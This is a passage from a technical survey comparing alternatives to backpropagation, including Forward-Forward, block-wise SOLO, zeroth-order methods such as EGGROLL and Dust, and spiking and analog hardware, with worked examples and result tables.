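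The second explanation is that deep layers lose the differences between inputs. Under the theorem's conditions, the similarity between any two pictures' activations approaches its maximum exponentially with depth, so a deep layer responds to a cat and a truck in nearly the same way. Backpropagation naturally corrects this, because two pictures that need different outputs produce different errors, which push their activations apart again. In the basic form of Forward-Forward, each picture's signal only pushes towards more or less goodness, so two pictures with nearly the same activations push in nearly the same direction.

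This second theorem rests on demanding assumptions. It treats each layer's weights as independent random draws from one distribution, which describes a network better before training than after. It also assumes that the layers shrink differences on average and that the activations are already fairly close to collapse. The comparison with backpropagation further assumes that error signals travel back through the later layers in nearly the same way for every input. From these assumptions, Wu and his co-authors conclude that the variety of the learning signals, summed over all layers, grows in proportion to depth under backpropagation but stays below a fixed limit under Forward-Forward.

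The experiments are more convincing than the theorems. One experiment divided a 12-layer image network into blocks and let gradients of the Forward-Forward loss flow within each block. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.0% with each layer trained separately to 76.2% with two blocks of six layers and 78.7% with all 12 layers in one block. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.7%, so isolation between layers accounts for most of the 33-point gap between training each layer separately and backpropagation. The other 7 points remain even when gradients can flow through all 12 layers, probably because goodness is a worse training objective than classification error.

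A second experiment tested the collapse more directly by spreading the updates evenly over many directions instead of a few. This raised Forward-Forward's accuracy in a small network from 47.4% to 57.7%, which suggests that the lack of variety does harm, but a gap of 21 points remained.

Forward-Forward does worst on language. Wu and his co-authors trained transformers of five sizes on web text. Going from 51 million to 124 million weights, the two largest sizes, lowered perplexity from 39 to 28 with backpropagation but raised it from 256 to 258 with Forward-Forward. They also tested a simpler local method that trains each layer on its own prediction of the correct answer. It reached a much better perplexity of 42 at the largest size, but its gap with backpropagation also grew with model size, from 1.20 times backpropagation's perplexity in the smallest model to 1.51 times in the largest.

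### Language models in blocks

SOLO, the block-wise method from September 2026, has come closest to backpropagation at a size that matters for language models. No gradient passes between its blocks, so each block except the last needs its own training target. Yin and colleagues provide this with a small extra network, called a head, that learns to predict the next token from the block's output. They discard the heads after training.

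To predict a token, a head needs an output layer that turns its activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 2,048 activations per position, this layer has over 65 million weights. Earlier block-wise methods gave each head its own output layer. In SOLO, every head uses a read-only copy of the model's final output layer from the previous training step. Only the loss at the end of the network updates the original. The copy therefore carries information from the last block to the earlier ones, but this information summarises past batches and doesn't include the error on the current example.

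The mathematics shows what the copy fixes. With backpropagation, the gradient at a block's output is a product of three factors:

g = Mᵀ Wᵀ δ

Here δ is the final prediction error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. W is the output layer, and M describes how the later blocks respond to small changes in this block's output. The ᵀ marks a grid of numbers with rows and columns swapped. The local gradient has the same form,

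ĝ = Jᵀ Vᵀ ε

but ε is the head's own prediction error, V is the head's output layer, and J describes the head instead of the later blocks. The difference between the two gradients splits into three parts:

ĝ − g = Jᵀ(V − W)ᵀε + Jᵀ Wᵀ(ε − δ) + (J − M)ᵀ Wᵀδ

Sharing the output layer makes V equal to W and removes the first part, apart from the one-step delay and a learned scaling factor. The other two parts remain because the head makes different mistakes from the full model and is much shallower than the blocks it stands in for. In a model with 40 million weights, the similarity between the local and true gradients was 0.32 with random output layers, 0.52 when each head learned its own and 0.70 with SOLO.

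Yin and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 15 billion tokens and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Weights | Backpropagation | SOLO, two blocks | SOLO, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

With two blocks, SOLO's perplexity was 3.6% higher than backpropagation's in the smallest model and 3.1% higher in the largest. With four blocks, the gap shrank from 11.2% in the smallest model to 6.1% in the largest. This narrowing with model size is the opposite of the trend for direct feedback alignment and Forward-Forward.

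Backpropagation still runs inside each block. The models have 24 layers, so with two blocks the gradient passes through 12 layers at a time, plus the head. These long stretches seem to matter more to performance than the shared output layer. At 1.3 billion weights, a two-block model whose heads learned their own output layers had a perplexity of 22.73, only 5.2% worse than full backpropagation. Sharing the output layer reduced this gap to 3.1%.

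The models were also trained on little text. The largest was trained on 15 billion tokens, or 7.5 per weight. A common guideline for making the best use of computation is about 20 per weight, and developers train leading models on trillions of tokens. The gap opened during the first 2 billion tokens and then stayed roughly constant in the two smaller models, which is a good sign, but runs this short can't show whether that would continue with a thousand times as much text.

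*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check because it used 20 tokens per weight and heads with their own output layers. At 400 million weights, perplexity was about 2.7% higher than with backpropagation for the best two-block model and about 6.4% higher for the best four-block model. These gaps are similar to SOLO's, although the models and test texts differ. For every type of head, the gap more than doubled between two blocks and four. As the models grew from 125 million to 400 million weights, the gap shrank in four-block models, but two of the three gaps in two-block models grew slightly. Each setting was run only once.

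Moon and colleagues also found a likely reason for the loss of quality. In the four-block models, the first block alone predicted the next token almost as well as the whole network, and the later blocks improved on it very little. With backpropagation, an early layer can learn features that help later layers but are useless for immediate prediction. Training a block on its own target does not reward such features. Training the first block to predict the next two tokens instead of one helped a little, but doing the same in every block except the last made the results worse.

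### Memory, speed and extra arithmetic

SOLO needs more arithmetic than backpropagation because the heads need training too. With two blocks, the heads add 11% to 13% per token. Yin and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of computation, so the comparison slightly favours SOLO. They did not try eight blocks in the quality tests because the heads would have added 89% at the smallest size. In Moon and colleagues' four-block models, the heads included private output layers and added 39% to 48% at 400 million weights, depending on the design.

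In return, SOLO saves memory. When four graphics chips each trained on different examples, the 2-billion-weight model needed 48.0 gigabytes per chip with backpropagation, 42.9 with two SOLO blocks and 26.7 with four. But training slowed from 62,000 tokens per second to 53,000 with two blocks and 46,000 with four.

SOLO can be faster than backpropagation when developers divide a model into a pipeline, with each chip holding a group of consecutive layers. With backpropagation, the first chip has to store the activations of several small batches while it waits for their gradients to return, and chips sit idle at the start and end of each step. With SOLO, each chip runs its own backward pass immediately and frees the memory. In a pipeline of eight chips, this cut the peak memory for activations from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes. The freed memory allowed larger batches, which raised throughput to 1.44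 times the best result of the standard backpropagation schedule. SOLO also loses little speed over slow connections, because chips don't have to send gradients back to each other. When Yin and colleagues limited the link between two halves of a model to one gigabit per second, throughput fell by 1.2% with SOLO and by 51% with backpropagation.

The figure of 1.44 comes from a 96-layer model in eight blocks, while the perplexity results come from 24-layer models in two or four blocks. When Yin and colleagues ran the 24-layer models as pipelines with a fixed batch size, SOLO reached only 0.72 to 0.91 times the throughput of backpropagation. Nobody has yet shown the large speed gain and the small loss of quality in the same language model. The speed gain would matter most to developers who train across many weakly connected machines, and less to a company with a fast data centre.

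### What separates the methods that scale

Local updates can work nearly as well as backpropagation when information about the output error reaches the early layers. In predictive coding, each weight changes according to quantities at its own two ends, but the activations carry error information back to the early layers while the network settles. A predictive coding network trained by Kerjan and colleagues came within about a point of backpropagation on ImageNet. Forward-Forward doesn't send error information back this way, and its results get worse relative to backpropagation as networks grow. Feedback alignment gives an even cleaner comparison, because improving only the feedback weights, with the same network and task, raised accuracy from 1% to almost 77%.

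A small experiment also suggests that a learning rule can recover part of the missing signal from the next layer alone. In *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, Perin, Anselmi and Deny used a computer search to find a learning rule for each layer of a three-layer network. The first layer's rule could use quantities from the first two layers but not the output, and the rule the search found used the second layer's activations. The network classified 67% of its test examples correctly, compared with 63% when the first layer did not learn and 71% with backpropagation. The inputs were single rows of 28 pixels from pictures of handwritten digits, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method scales.

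Block-wise methods get most of this signal from backpropagation, and longer blocks preserve more of it. On images, they lose very little accuracy. Yin and colleagues split a 50-layer network into two blocks and got 76.2% to 76.3% on ImageNet, against 76.5% for full backpropagation. With four blocks, accuracy was 75.0% to 75.2%. On language, training every layer separately did worse and worse as models grew, while SOLO's gap to full backpropagation narrowed. These experiments differ in several ways, so block length may not fully explain the results. Similarity to the true gradient doesn't fully explain them either. When Yin and colleagues trained a model with a frozen output layer from a finished SOLO model, its local gradients were about as close to the true ones as SOLO's, but its perplexity was different.

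So far, each successful method gives up one of the advantages that made alternatives to backpropagation attractive. With weight mirrors, each layer must still wait for the error signal from the layer above. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation replace the backward pass with a settling process that is slow on ordinary chips. SOLO removes the wait between blocks of layers but still uses backpropagation within each block.

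## Learning by random perturbation

In the two-weight example, backpropagation computed the slope of the loss with respect to the middle activation by multiplying the output error by the second weight. Two forward passes give the same slope without a backward pass. The middle activation starts at 0.5. Raising it by 0.1 moves the output to 1.2 and the loss to 0.32, and lowering it by 0.1 moves the output to 0.8 and the loss to 0.72. The loss falls by 0.4 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is exactly -2. Multiplying by the input of 1 gives the first weight's slope, also -2. The earlier estimate from a single upward nudge was -1.98 because the loss is curved, and measuring on both sides cancels the error from that curvature.

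Zeroth-order methods learn only from measured losses. The best-known family, evolution strategies, tests a population of randomly changed networks and moves the weights towards the changes that did well. The weakness of zeroth-order methods is noise, and most of the recent progress has come from making each measurement use fewer computing resources or provide more information.

### Why the noise grows with the model

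Nudging one weight at a time takes far too many forward passes, so zeroth-order methods change all the weights at once. A standard version of the estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) × Σⱼ zⱼ × [L(θ + εzⱼ) − L(θ − εzⱼ)] / 2ε

where θ is the list of weights, L is the loss, each zⱼ is a random list of +1s and -1s, ε is the size of the change and n is the number of random directions. With a single direction and a small ε, the estimate for weight i works out as

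ĝᵢ = gᵢ + zᵢ × (the sum of gₖzₖ over all the other weights)

where g is the true gradient. The second term averages to zero over many directions, but in any one trial it gives weight i the credit or blame for every other weight. When both weights in the example rise together, the loss changes at a rate of -2.5, so the estimate for each weight is -2.5. The second weight's true slope is only -0.5, and the other -2 belongs to the first weight.

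When these errors are added up, the expected squared length of the error, divided by the squared length of the true gradient, is (d − 1)/n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of directions. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) proves this for small changes. With two weights and one direction, the ratio is 1, so the error is as long as the gradient. With a million weights and 64 directions, the ratio is about 15,600, so the error is 125 times as long as the gradient.

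Keeping the ratio constant therefore means testing ten times as many directions on a model ten times as large. Each forward pass also takes ten times as much compute, so a training step takes a hundred times as much, compared with ten times as much with backpropagation.

A noisy estimate can still train a network, because errors from different steps partly cancel if the steps are small. But small steps also require more computation. Chaubard and colleagues trained recurrent language models with about 8.4 million weights for roughly 150 GPU-hours each. The loss was 2.00 nats per byte of text (lower is better) with 64 directions per step, 2.11 with 256, and 2.00 with 1,024. The runs with more directions had better estimates but made fewer updates.

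Dividing the model into two experts worked better, lowering the loss to 1.76. Each expert learned from its own cluster of texts and had its own loss, so changes to one did not add noise to the other's score. Part of the improvement came from speed, since the smaller experts completed 2.2 times as many updates per GPU-hour. After equal numbers of updates, the experts still had a lower loss, 1.87 compared with 2.00 for the undivided model. However, the experts cannot learn shared features together, and learning such features is a large part of what makes a big language model useful.

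### Perturbing activations instead of weights

The calculation at the start of this section changed an activation rather than a weight, which leaves far fewer slopes to estimate in a large network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but only 1,000 output activations. The slopes for the weights can be calculated from the slopes for those activations and the layer's inputs, which the forward pass has already produced, so only the 1,000 activation slopes need to be estimated.

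In general, for a layer with q inputs and k outputs, the error ratio is about kq/n when perturbing the weights and k/n when perturbing the activations, which is smaller by a factor of q. *An Educated Guess* derives this result and lists conditions that weaken it. One is using a single score for a whole batch. Every example shares the same weight perturbation, but each has its own activations, so a single score mixes the noise from all of them. Perturbing several layers at once has a similar effect.

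Researchers have known about node perturbation for decades. The 2025 workshop paper *Zoop it! Efficient Zero-Order Optimization with Output Perturbation* proposed using it to fine-tune large models, where randomly changing all the weights had led to slow convergence.

### EGGROLL and cheap populations

In November 2025 Sarkar and colleagues took a different approach with EGGROLL, the evolution strategy that did well in fine-tuning. It still changes weights, but each trial takes much less computing time. Graphics chips are fast when they can load a grid of weights once and use it for many calculations. An ordinary evolution strategy gives every member of the population its own randomly changed grid, so the chip spends most of its time loading weights.

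EGGROLL builds each random grid from two thin strips of random numbers, A and B. In the simplest case, each strip is a single column, and multiplying every number in one by every number in the other fills the whole grid. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The chip never has to build the changed grid, because

(W + σABᵀ)x = Wx + σA(Bᵀx)

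Here W is the grid of weights, x is the layer's input and σ is the size of the change. Every member of the population shares W and adds only a small correction. Computers working together need to exchange only their scores, because each can recreate the others' random numbers from a shared seed.

EGGROLL trained models with billions of weights about a hundred times faster than an ordinary evolution strategy when populations were large. It reached up to 91% of the speed of running a model without training it. Its largest population had 1,048,576 members, compared with 1,440 in a well-known 2017 study.

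Kaya and Hashemi calculated that using thin strips restricts the search but adds only 0.098% to the noise for a grid of this size. They also constructed an artificial problem in which the average update pushes the weights away from a good solution, though this happens only when the random changes are large enough to reach regions where the loss curves in complicated ways. The more serious limit is that EGGROLL's noise, like that of ordinary evolution strategies, still grows with the number of weights. EGGROLL reduces the computation per trial but not the number of trials needed.

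Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a recurrent language model that calculates entirely with whole numbers. Backpropagation works poorly on such a model because rounding leaves no usable slopes. With the largest population, the model's loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer that used ordinary decimal numbers and was trained by backpropagation. This is good evidence that evolution strategies can train unusual networks. It is weak evidence that they learn better, because the two networks had different designs and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, which works poorly for transformers. When Chaubard and colleagues tried EGGROLL on their own small recurrent model, its loss was 2.21 nats per byte, worse than the 2.00 to 2.11 of the simpler random method.

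Fine-tuning suits evolution strategies better. EGGROLL was competitive on reasoning tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the scores of several answers to the same question. Backpropagation loses much of its usual advantage in this setting, because the model gets a single score for a long answer instead of a separate error for every token.

Kaya and Hashemi then improved the method by scoring each random change against the average of the others, so each direction needs one trial instead of two. They tested models of up to 14 billion weights. Given equal time, the largest model scored 7.9 percentage points higher on school maths problems than it did with EGGROLL.

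### Early attempts at pretraining

Pretraining starts from random weights, so the model has to learn everything from the noisy signal. *Zeroth Order Optimization for Pretraining Language Models* (Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad et al., 2025) said that zeroth-order methods had proved useful for fine-tuning but that nobody had studied them for pretraining.

That October, *EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used an evolution strategy to train a model with about a billion weights from random initial values. The loss fell, but with a population of 30 and a standard run of 1,000 steps, training used only about 30,000 scores to adjust a billion weights. The experiments did not include a model trained by backpropagation for comparison. Loss can fall quite a bit when a model merely learns which tokens are common, so this result is weak evidence that the method could produce a useful language model.

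### How Dust works

The most ambitious attempt so far is Dust, which the small research company Q Labs published in October 2026. *Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as the first zeroth-order method that can compete with backpropagation at pretraining transformers. It changes activations independently at every token, so a text of a thousand tokens provides a thousand small experiments in one forward pass. Dahal and colleagues call this a virtual population because the computer never has to create the separate networks.

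The Chinese technology outlet Synced gives the procedure in detail in 机器之心's *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026). The computer first runs the network normally and records the loss at each token. It then adds random noise to a layer's output at every token,

yₜ → yₜ + σaₜ

where yₜ is the output at token t, aₜ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Next it measures how much the loss improved at each token. In a language model, a change at one token can also affect predictions further on. The reward for the noise at token t therefore includes improvements at later tokens, which count for less the further away they are.

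The computer then multiplies each piece of noise by its reward and averages over repeated samples. In the two-weight example, noise of +0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.32, so the reward is 0.18. Noise of -0.1 raises the loss to 0.72, so the reward is -0.22. Multiplying noise by reward gives 0.018 and 0.022, which average 0.02. Dividing by the squared size of the noise, 0.01, gives 2, so the activation should rise, which agrees with its slope of -2. Multiplying by the layer's input gives a change for the weights, which an ordinary optimiser then applies.

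Scoring each token separately solves much of the problem with shared scores. The noise at one token mostly affects the loss at that token and those soon after it, so each score combines the effects of fewer changes. Dust also handles different types of layer in separate passes, so that their noise doesn't interfere.

The layers inside attention, the part of a transformer that lets positions in the text exchange information, need a different method. Dust measures how the noise changes attention's output and combines this with an error signal it has already estimated for that output, instead of using the token losses directly. Using one error signal to work out another is close to what the chain rule does, so Dust isn't pure trial and error.

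### What Dust achieved

Dahal and colleagues trained transformers with 2 million to 243 million weights on web text. With plain gradient descent as the optimiser, Dust matched backpropagation at large populations and beat it in several settings. Dust fell behind with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The AdamW result matters more because developers of language models almost always use Adam or more advanced optimisers.

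Some of the strongest claims rest on extrapolation. 机器之心 points out that several of the wins over backpropagation come from fitted curves rather than completed training runs. Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that the claim that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL is also an extrapolation. In a direct comparison, however, Dust with 64 noise samples still did better than EGGROLL with a population of 16,384.

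The most surprising result is that the model with 243 million weights beat one about 120 times smaller at most population sizes, even though in theory larger models should be harder to train by random perturbation. Dahal and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of each trial. Lower loss alone doesn't prove this, since larger models usually reach a lower loss with backpropagation too. A better test would be whether the gap in loss between this method and backpropagation shrinks as the model grows. Dahal and colleagues do report that the larger models gained more from extra samples, which is better evidence than lower loss alone.

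The researchers also compared Dust's estimates with the true gradient. The estimates were closer to the gradient's direction when the population was larger, and they stayed well aligned with it at every scale tested, up to a billion tokens. The actual pretraining runs used at most 20 million tokens.

An outside group, SOTAAZ Lab, has tried to reproduce the results. According to 机器之心, the group's tests roughly confirmed the comparison in which backpropagation used plain gradient descent and a single pass through the data, but the difference between Dust and backpropagation was very small, rather than the clear advantage that the paper emphasised. When SOTAAZ Lab gave backpropagation a better optimiser, or let it go through the same data several times, backpropagation was clearly ahead and used far less compute. Dust's developers accept that it would have to use several orders of magnitude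 less compute before it could replace backpropagation.

### The Noise contest

The compute needed then fell faster than Q Labs expected. Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) is a public contest to pretrain a transformer with a fixed architecture and 37.7 million weights on 10 million tokens of web text. The rules allow at most one pass through the data and forbid any backward pass, whether automatic or written by hand. One track rewards the lowest loss, and the other the shortest time to a loss of 4.2.

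| | Time to a loss of 4.2 | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dust with AdamW, at the start | 1.76 hours | 4.167 |
| Best entries after ten days | 1.6 seconds | 3.676 |
| Backpropagation with Adam | not given | 3.769 |

The speed record improved about 4,000-fold in ten days. The lowest perplexity fell from about 65 to 39.5, compared with about 43 for backpropagation with Adam. But the best entry used a better optimiser than Adam, and backpropagation with that optimiser still does better, so the contest has not yet produced a better way of assigning credit than backpropagation.

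Part of the speed-up came from ordinary engineering, such as faster code and splitting the work among several chips. The biggest gain came from replacing random noise with a chosen set of patterns called a Hadamard cycle. The smallest cycle consists of the two directions that recovered the exact gradient in the two-weight example, one raising both weights and one raising the first while lowering the second. As long as the changes are small, the influence of the other units on each unit's estimate cancels exactly over a full cycle, whereas with random noise it cancels only on average. A full cycle for a layer with 512 units takes 512 patterns.

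This method freezes attention, so it misses some of the effects that one token has on others. Other contestants recovered part of the lost information with extra measurements, which brought the best loss below that of backpropagation with Adam. Another entry measured the error signal once at the top of the network and passed it to every block, much like the methods that send the output error directly to each layer.

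These improvements make the fastest entries look less and less like random search. The improvements work because contestants used their knowledge of how a transformer is built to decide what to measure. Contestants made progress largely by reintroducing the analytic structure that Q Labs had set out to replace with brute-force computation.

### What a small model can show

The contest does show that forward passes alone can train a transformer to a respectable loss, at least at this size. The rapid improvement also suggests that few people had seriously tried before, so more easy gains may remain.

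It is much weaker evidence about leading models. The model had 37.7 million weights and trained on ten million tokens, about a quarter of a token per weight, when the usual guideline is 20. By the rule of six operations per weight for each token, backpropagation needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for the whole run, which a modern graphics chip can do in a few seconds. The largest SOLO model, which learned in blocks, had about 50 times as many weights and trained on 1,500 times as much text, but was still a small language model.

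Short runs are also probably the easiest case for a noisy method. Early in training, almost every example pushes the weights in similar directions, because the model is learning things like the frequency of common words. Later improvements are smaller and depend on rarer patterns, so noise can hide them more easily. The billion-token alignment result is some evidence against this worry, but nobody has shown that Dust can match a good optimiser over a long training run.

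Width is another obstacle. Perturbing activations instead of weights leaves fewer slopes to estimate, but the number still grows with the layer's width, so a layer ten times as wide needs about ten times as many measurements for the same accuracy at each token. Averaging over many tokens helps, because they all use the same weights. Even so, backpropagation finds all of those slopes with about as much computation as two forward passes, however wide the layer is.

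Speed contests can also produce large gains that depend on the exact task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest that allows backpropagation, each new record for most of 2025 improved on the last by a few percent or less. In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints based on short sequences of tokens (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). The hints helped the model reach a fixed loss quickly, but that doesn't mean a leading model would train six times as fast with them.

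Q Labs acknowledges that most records refine earlier ones and suit this one setting, and that scaling up "will require more fundamental changes". It decided to move both tracks to 30 million tokens. No later record seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A more informative test would compare models of several sizes, as Filipovich and colleagues did for direct feedback alignment. If the gap between a contest method and well-tuned backpropagation stayed constant or narrowed as computation increased a hundredfold, that would be far stronger evidence that the method scales than another record at one size.

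### Will search win when computation is plentiful?

Q Labs believes that backpropagation will inevitably be replaced. It bases its case on the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which make good use of more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human insight. Dahal and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Starting from human games helped at first, but with enough computation pure self-play did better. They suggest that backpropagation may be a similar shortcut, which helps while computation is scarce but limits which networks people can train and how well training explores the possible solutions. They argue that better exploration might also let networks learn from less data.

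The example doesn't support the conclusion very well. AlphaGo Zero didn't use human games, but its neural network still learned by backpropagation. Backpropagation is also a general method that makes good use of more computation, and has arguably been the best illustration of the bitter lesson for over a decade.

A zeroth-order method that needs a thousand times as much computation as backpropagation for the same update will still need a thousand times as much after computation becomes a million times cheaper. A developer could use the same budget to train a much larger model by backpropagation. So cheaper computation would make zeroth-order methods competitive only if backpropagation runs out of good ways to use additional computation, or if search finds solutions that gradients can't.

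The evidence for the second possibility is weak. Larger populations make Dust's estimates more like the true gradient, so much of the extra computation goes toward approximating something that backpropagation computes with much less. In very large networks, evolution strategies that change weights are stable only when the random changes are tiny. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the updates then converge to the gradient, which removes any advantage from testing more distant weights. Their proof doesn't cover Dust, and Dust's wins over plain gradient descent may come from something useful in the noise. But if so, developers could try adding noise to backpropagation with almost no extra computation.

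Running out of data is a more plausible route. If developers have used up the good text but still have spare computation, a method that learned more from each token could be worth using even if it needed far more computation. Q Labs has made learning more from limited data its main research interest. So far, though, the SOTAAZ Lab replication is evidence against this route, because backpropagation took a clear lead when it could reuse the same data.

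The strongest case for random search is that it could train networks that backpropagation can't train well. EGGROLL's integer-only model is an early example, and other such networks might make hard yes-or-no decisions or call outside programs partway through. If one of these designs were much better than a transformer, developers might accept a learning rule that needs more compute. Nobody has found a design that much better yet, and smooth approximations often let backpropagation train networks that seem incompatible with it.

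## Spiking networks and physical hardware

Random search is an alternative to backpropagation on ordinary chips. New hardware could also displace backpropagation, because a developer who moved to a machine that could not run it would need a different learning rule, even if backpropagation still worked well elsewhere. Much lower energy use might justify a move to brain-inspired chips or analog devices. But so far, the largest networks run on these machines were first trained by backpropagation on ordinary chips.

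### How a spiking unit works

An ordinary unit turns its inputs into a number straight away. A spiking unit instead has a voltage that builds up over time, and it sends a brief pulse, called a spike, when the voltage reaches a threshold. The most common simple model is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

Here V is the voltage, V₀ is its resting value, I is the incoming current, R converts current into voltage, and τ sets how slowly the unit responds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest.

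Suppose the resting voltage is 0, the threshold is 1, τ is 20 milliseconds and R × I is 1.5. When the voltage is 0.8, it rises at a rate of (−0.8 + 1.5)/20 = 0.035 per millisecond, so after a step of one millisecond it is 0.835. Starting from rest, the unit reaches the threshold after 22 steps, sends a spike and resets to 0. Doubling the input cuts this to 8 steps, so a stronger input produces more frequent spikes. If R × I is 0.9, the voltage levels off at 0.9 and the unit never fires.

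A chip can save energy with spiking units because it only has to process connections from units that have just fired. All spikes are the same size, so the receiving unit can add up the connection weights without multiplying them.

### Learning from spikes

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a local learning rule that biologists have observed in real neurons. If one neuron fires within about 20 milliseconds before another, the connection from the first to the second gets stronger. If it fires just after, the connection gets weaker. The rule therefore strengthens inputs that help cause a spike, but the change doesn't depend on whether that spike helped the network with its task.

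Some rules, such as e-prop, add this information. E-prop keeps a running record of the recent activity of the two units at each connection, and combines it with an error signal broadcast from the output. The network can then learn as it runs, without going back through earlier time steps. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, e-prop came close to backpropagation's performance on speech sounds and two Atari games, but nobody has shown it working on full ImageNet or a large language model.

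Large spiking networks usually learn by backpropagation with surrogate gradients, which take each spike's slope from a smooth curve, such as the sigmoid σ(10(V − 1)), which rises steeply from 0 to 1 around the threshold. With this curve, a unit with a voltage of 0.95 gets a slope of about 2.4, and one with a voltage of 0.5 gets about 0.07. The error signal therefore mostly changes units with voltages near the threshold, because a small change in weights could affect whether they fire.

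Al Mubasher and Awad report these results:

| Network | How it learned | Images correct |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network with 6,400 excitatory units | Spike timing | 95% (handwritten digits) |
| Spikformer | Surrogate gradients | 74.81% (ImageNet) |
| SpikeZIP-TF | Backpropagation in an ordinary network, then conversion to spikes | 83.82% (ImageNet) |
| QKFormer | Surrogate gradients | 85.65% (ImageNet) |

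The result in the first row is weaker than it looks because handwritten digits are a much easier task than ImageNet. QKFormer has about 65 million weights, roughly as many as Spikformer, so most of its 11-point lead must come from better design or training. This progress makes spiking networks more competitive but doesn't reduce the need for backpropagation.

### What neuromorphic chips have run

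The main neuromorphic chips differ in how much they can learn. IBM's TrueNorth cannot learn on the chip. Intel's Loihi 2 and the partly analog BrainScaleS-2 can, but only with local rules. SpiNNaker2, from Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible because its 152 small processors run network models as software. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 spiking units and draws less than 250 milliwatts at baseline. Each processor also has a circuit for the large multiplications in ordinary deep learning. The team acknowledges that neuromorphic demonstrations still lag behind mainstream AI.

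The most relevant test for language models is on Loihi 2. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, took a finished model with 370 million weights, rounded its numbers to suit the chip and estimated its energy use from a preliminary implementation. The model is not a transformer, and its weights are restricted so that the chip can add instead of multiply. The other Loihi 2 test in this table, from *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), removed noise from audio. Both used the Jetson Orin Nano, a small graphics chip for portable devices, as the baseline:

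| Task | Loihi 2 | Jetson |
|---|---|---|
| Generate one token of text | 405 millijoules | 719 millijoules |
| Process one step of audio, one at a time | 1.1 millijoules | 36.5 millijoules |
| Process one step of audio, ten at a time on the Jetson | 1.1 millijoules | 3.7 millijoules |

Loihi 2's advantage in the audio test shrinks from 32-fold to about 3-fold when the Jetson processes ten steps together. The Jetson also used 32-bit numbers while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, so a better-optimised Jetson version might narrow the gap further. In the text test, the Jetson ran a different model, a transformer with 400 million weights.

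Abreu and colleagues also ran their model on an H100, a large data-centre chip. When generating one text at a time, the H100 used about 10,000 millijoules per token, roughly 25 times as much as Loihi 2. When reading a long text, which allowed it to process many tokens in parallel, it used as little as 0.9 millijoules per token, against 3.7 for Loihi 2. The second comparison is probably more relevant to data centres, because their operators try to keep chips busy by serving many users at once. Neuromorphic chips look much better suited to a device that serves one person or processes sound from one microphone.

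Many published energy figures for spiking networks are estimates. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) surveyed 17 recent papers on spiking transformers and language models and found that none had measured energy on neuromorphic hardware. Most had counted operations and multiplied by the energy of a single addition. This leaves out the energy needed to read a weight from memory for each spike, which on Loihi 2 is about 26 times the energy of that addition. In Oh and Lee's simulator, three published spiking transformers used at least 10 to 26 times as much energy as their papers had estimated. However, the simulator's predictions for one audio task were 11 to 22 times too low.

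Measurements also depend on which parts of the system are counted. Oh and Lee mention two published reports of the same Loihi measurement that differ sevenfold, because only one includes the chip's built-in conventional processors. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) found that loading the network onto SpiNNaker2 and reading out the results took 10 to 100 times as much energy as on a consumer processor or graphics chip.

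### Analog and optical devices

Analog devices can go further by using voltages and currents to do the arithmetic. In a resistive crossbar, each weight is the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current flows through it. Applying an input of 0.1 volts to a cell with a conductance of 3 microsiemens produces a current of 0.3 microamps. If a second cell on the same wire adds 0.2 microamps, the wire carries 0.5 microamps. The crossbar has multiplied each input by its weight and added the results without moving the weights out of memory.

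The difficulty is connecting many such layers. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) warn that converting signals between analog and digital can use more energy than the analog calculation. They describe a proposed analog circuit for attention that would use up to 10,000 times less energy than graphics chips, with text quality comparable to GPT-2, a model from 2019. Size is another limit, because the largest programmable crossbar chips hold fewer than 100 million weights, while leading models have around a trillion, according to *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

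Optical devices multiply by passing light through adjustable materials. Each multiplication needs less light energy as the list of inputs gets longer, so the advantage over digital chips should grow with model size. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) cites a projection that optical hardware could run current language models about 100 times as efficiently as the best digital chips of 2023. The projection is a calculation about plausible future hardware, and the physical networks researchers have trained so far are tiny compared with current language models.

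### Why a device might need its own learning rule

No two analog devices are exactly alike. Suppose a developer simulates the two-weight network from the first section and trains it to weights of 1 and 2, which give the target output of 2. If the second connection in the real device is 10% too strong, the device outputs 2.2. A deep network has many such errors, and they can build up from layer to layer. They can also change as the device warms up or ages.

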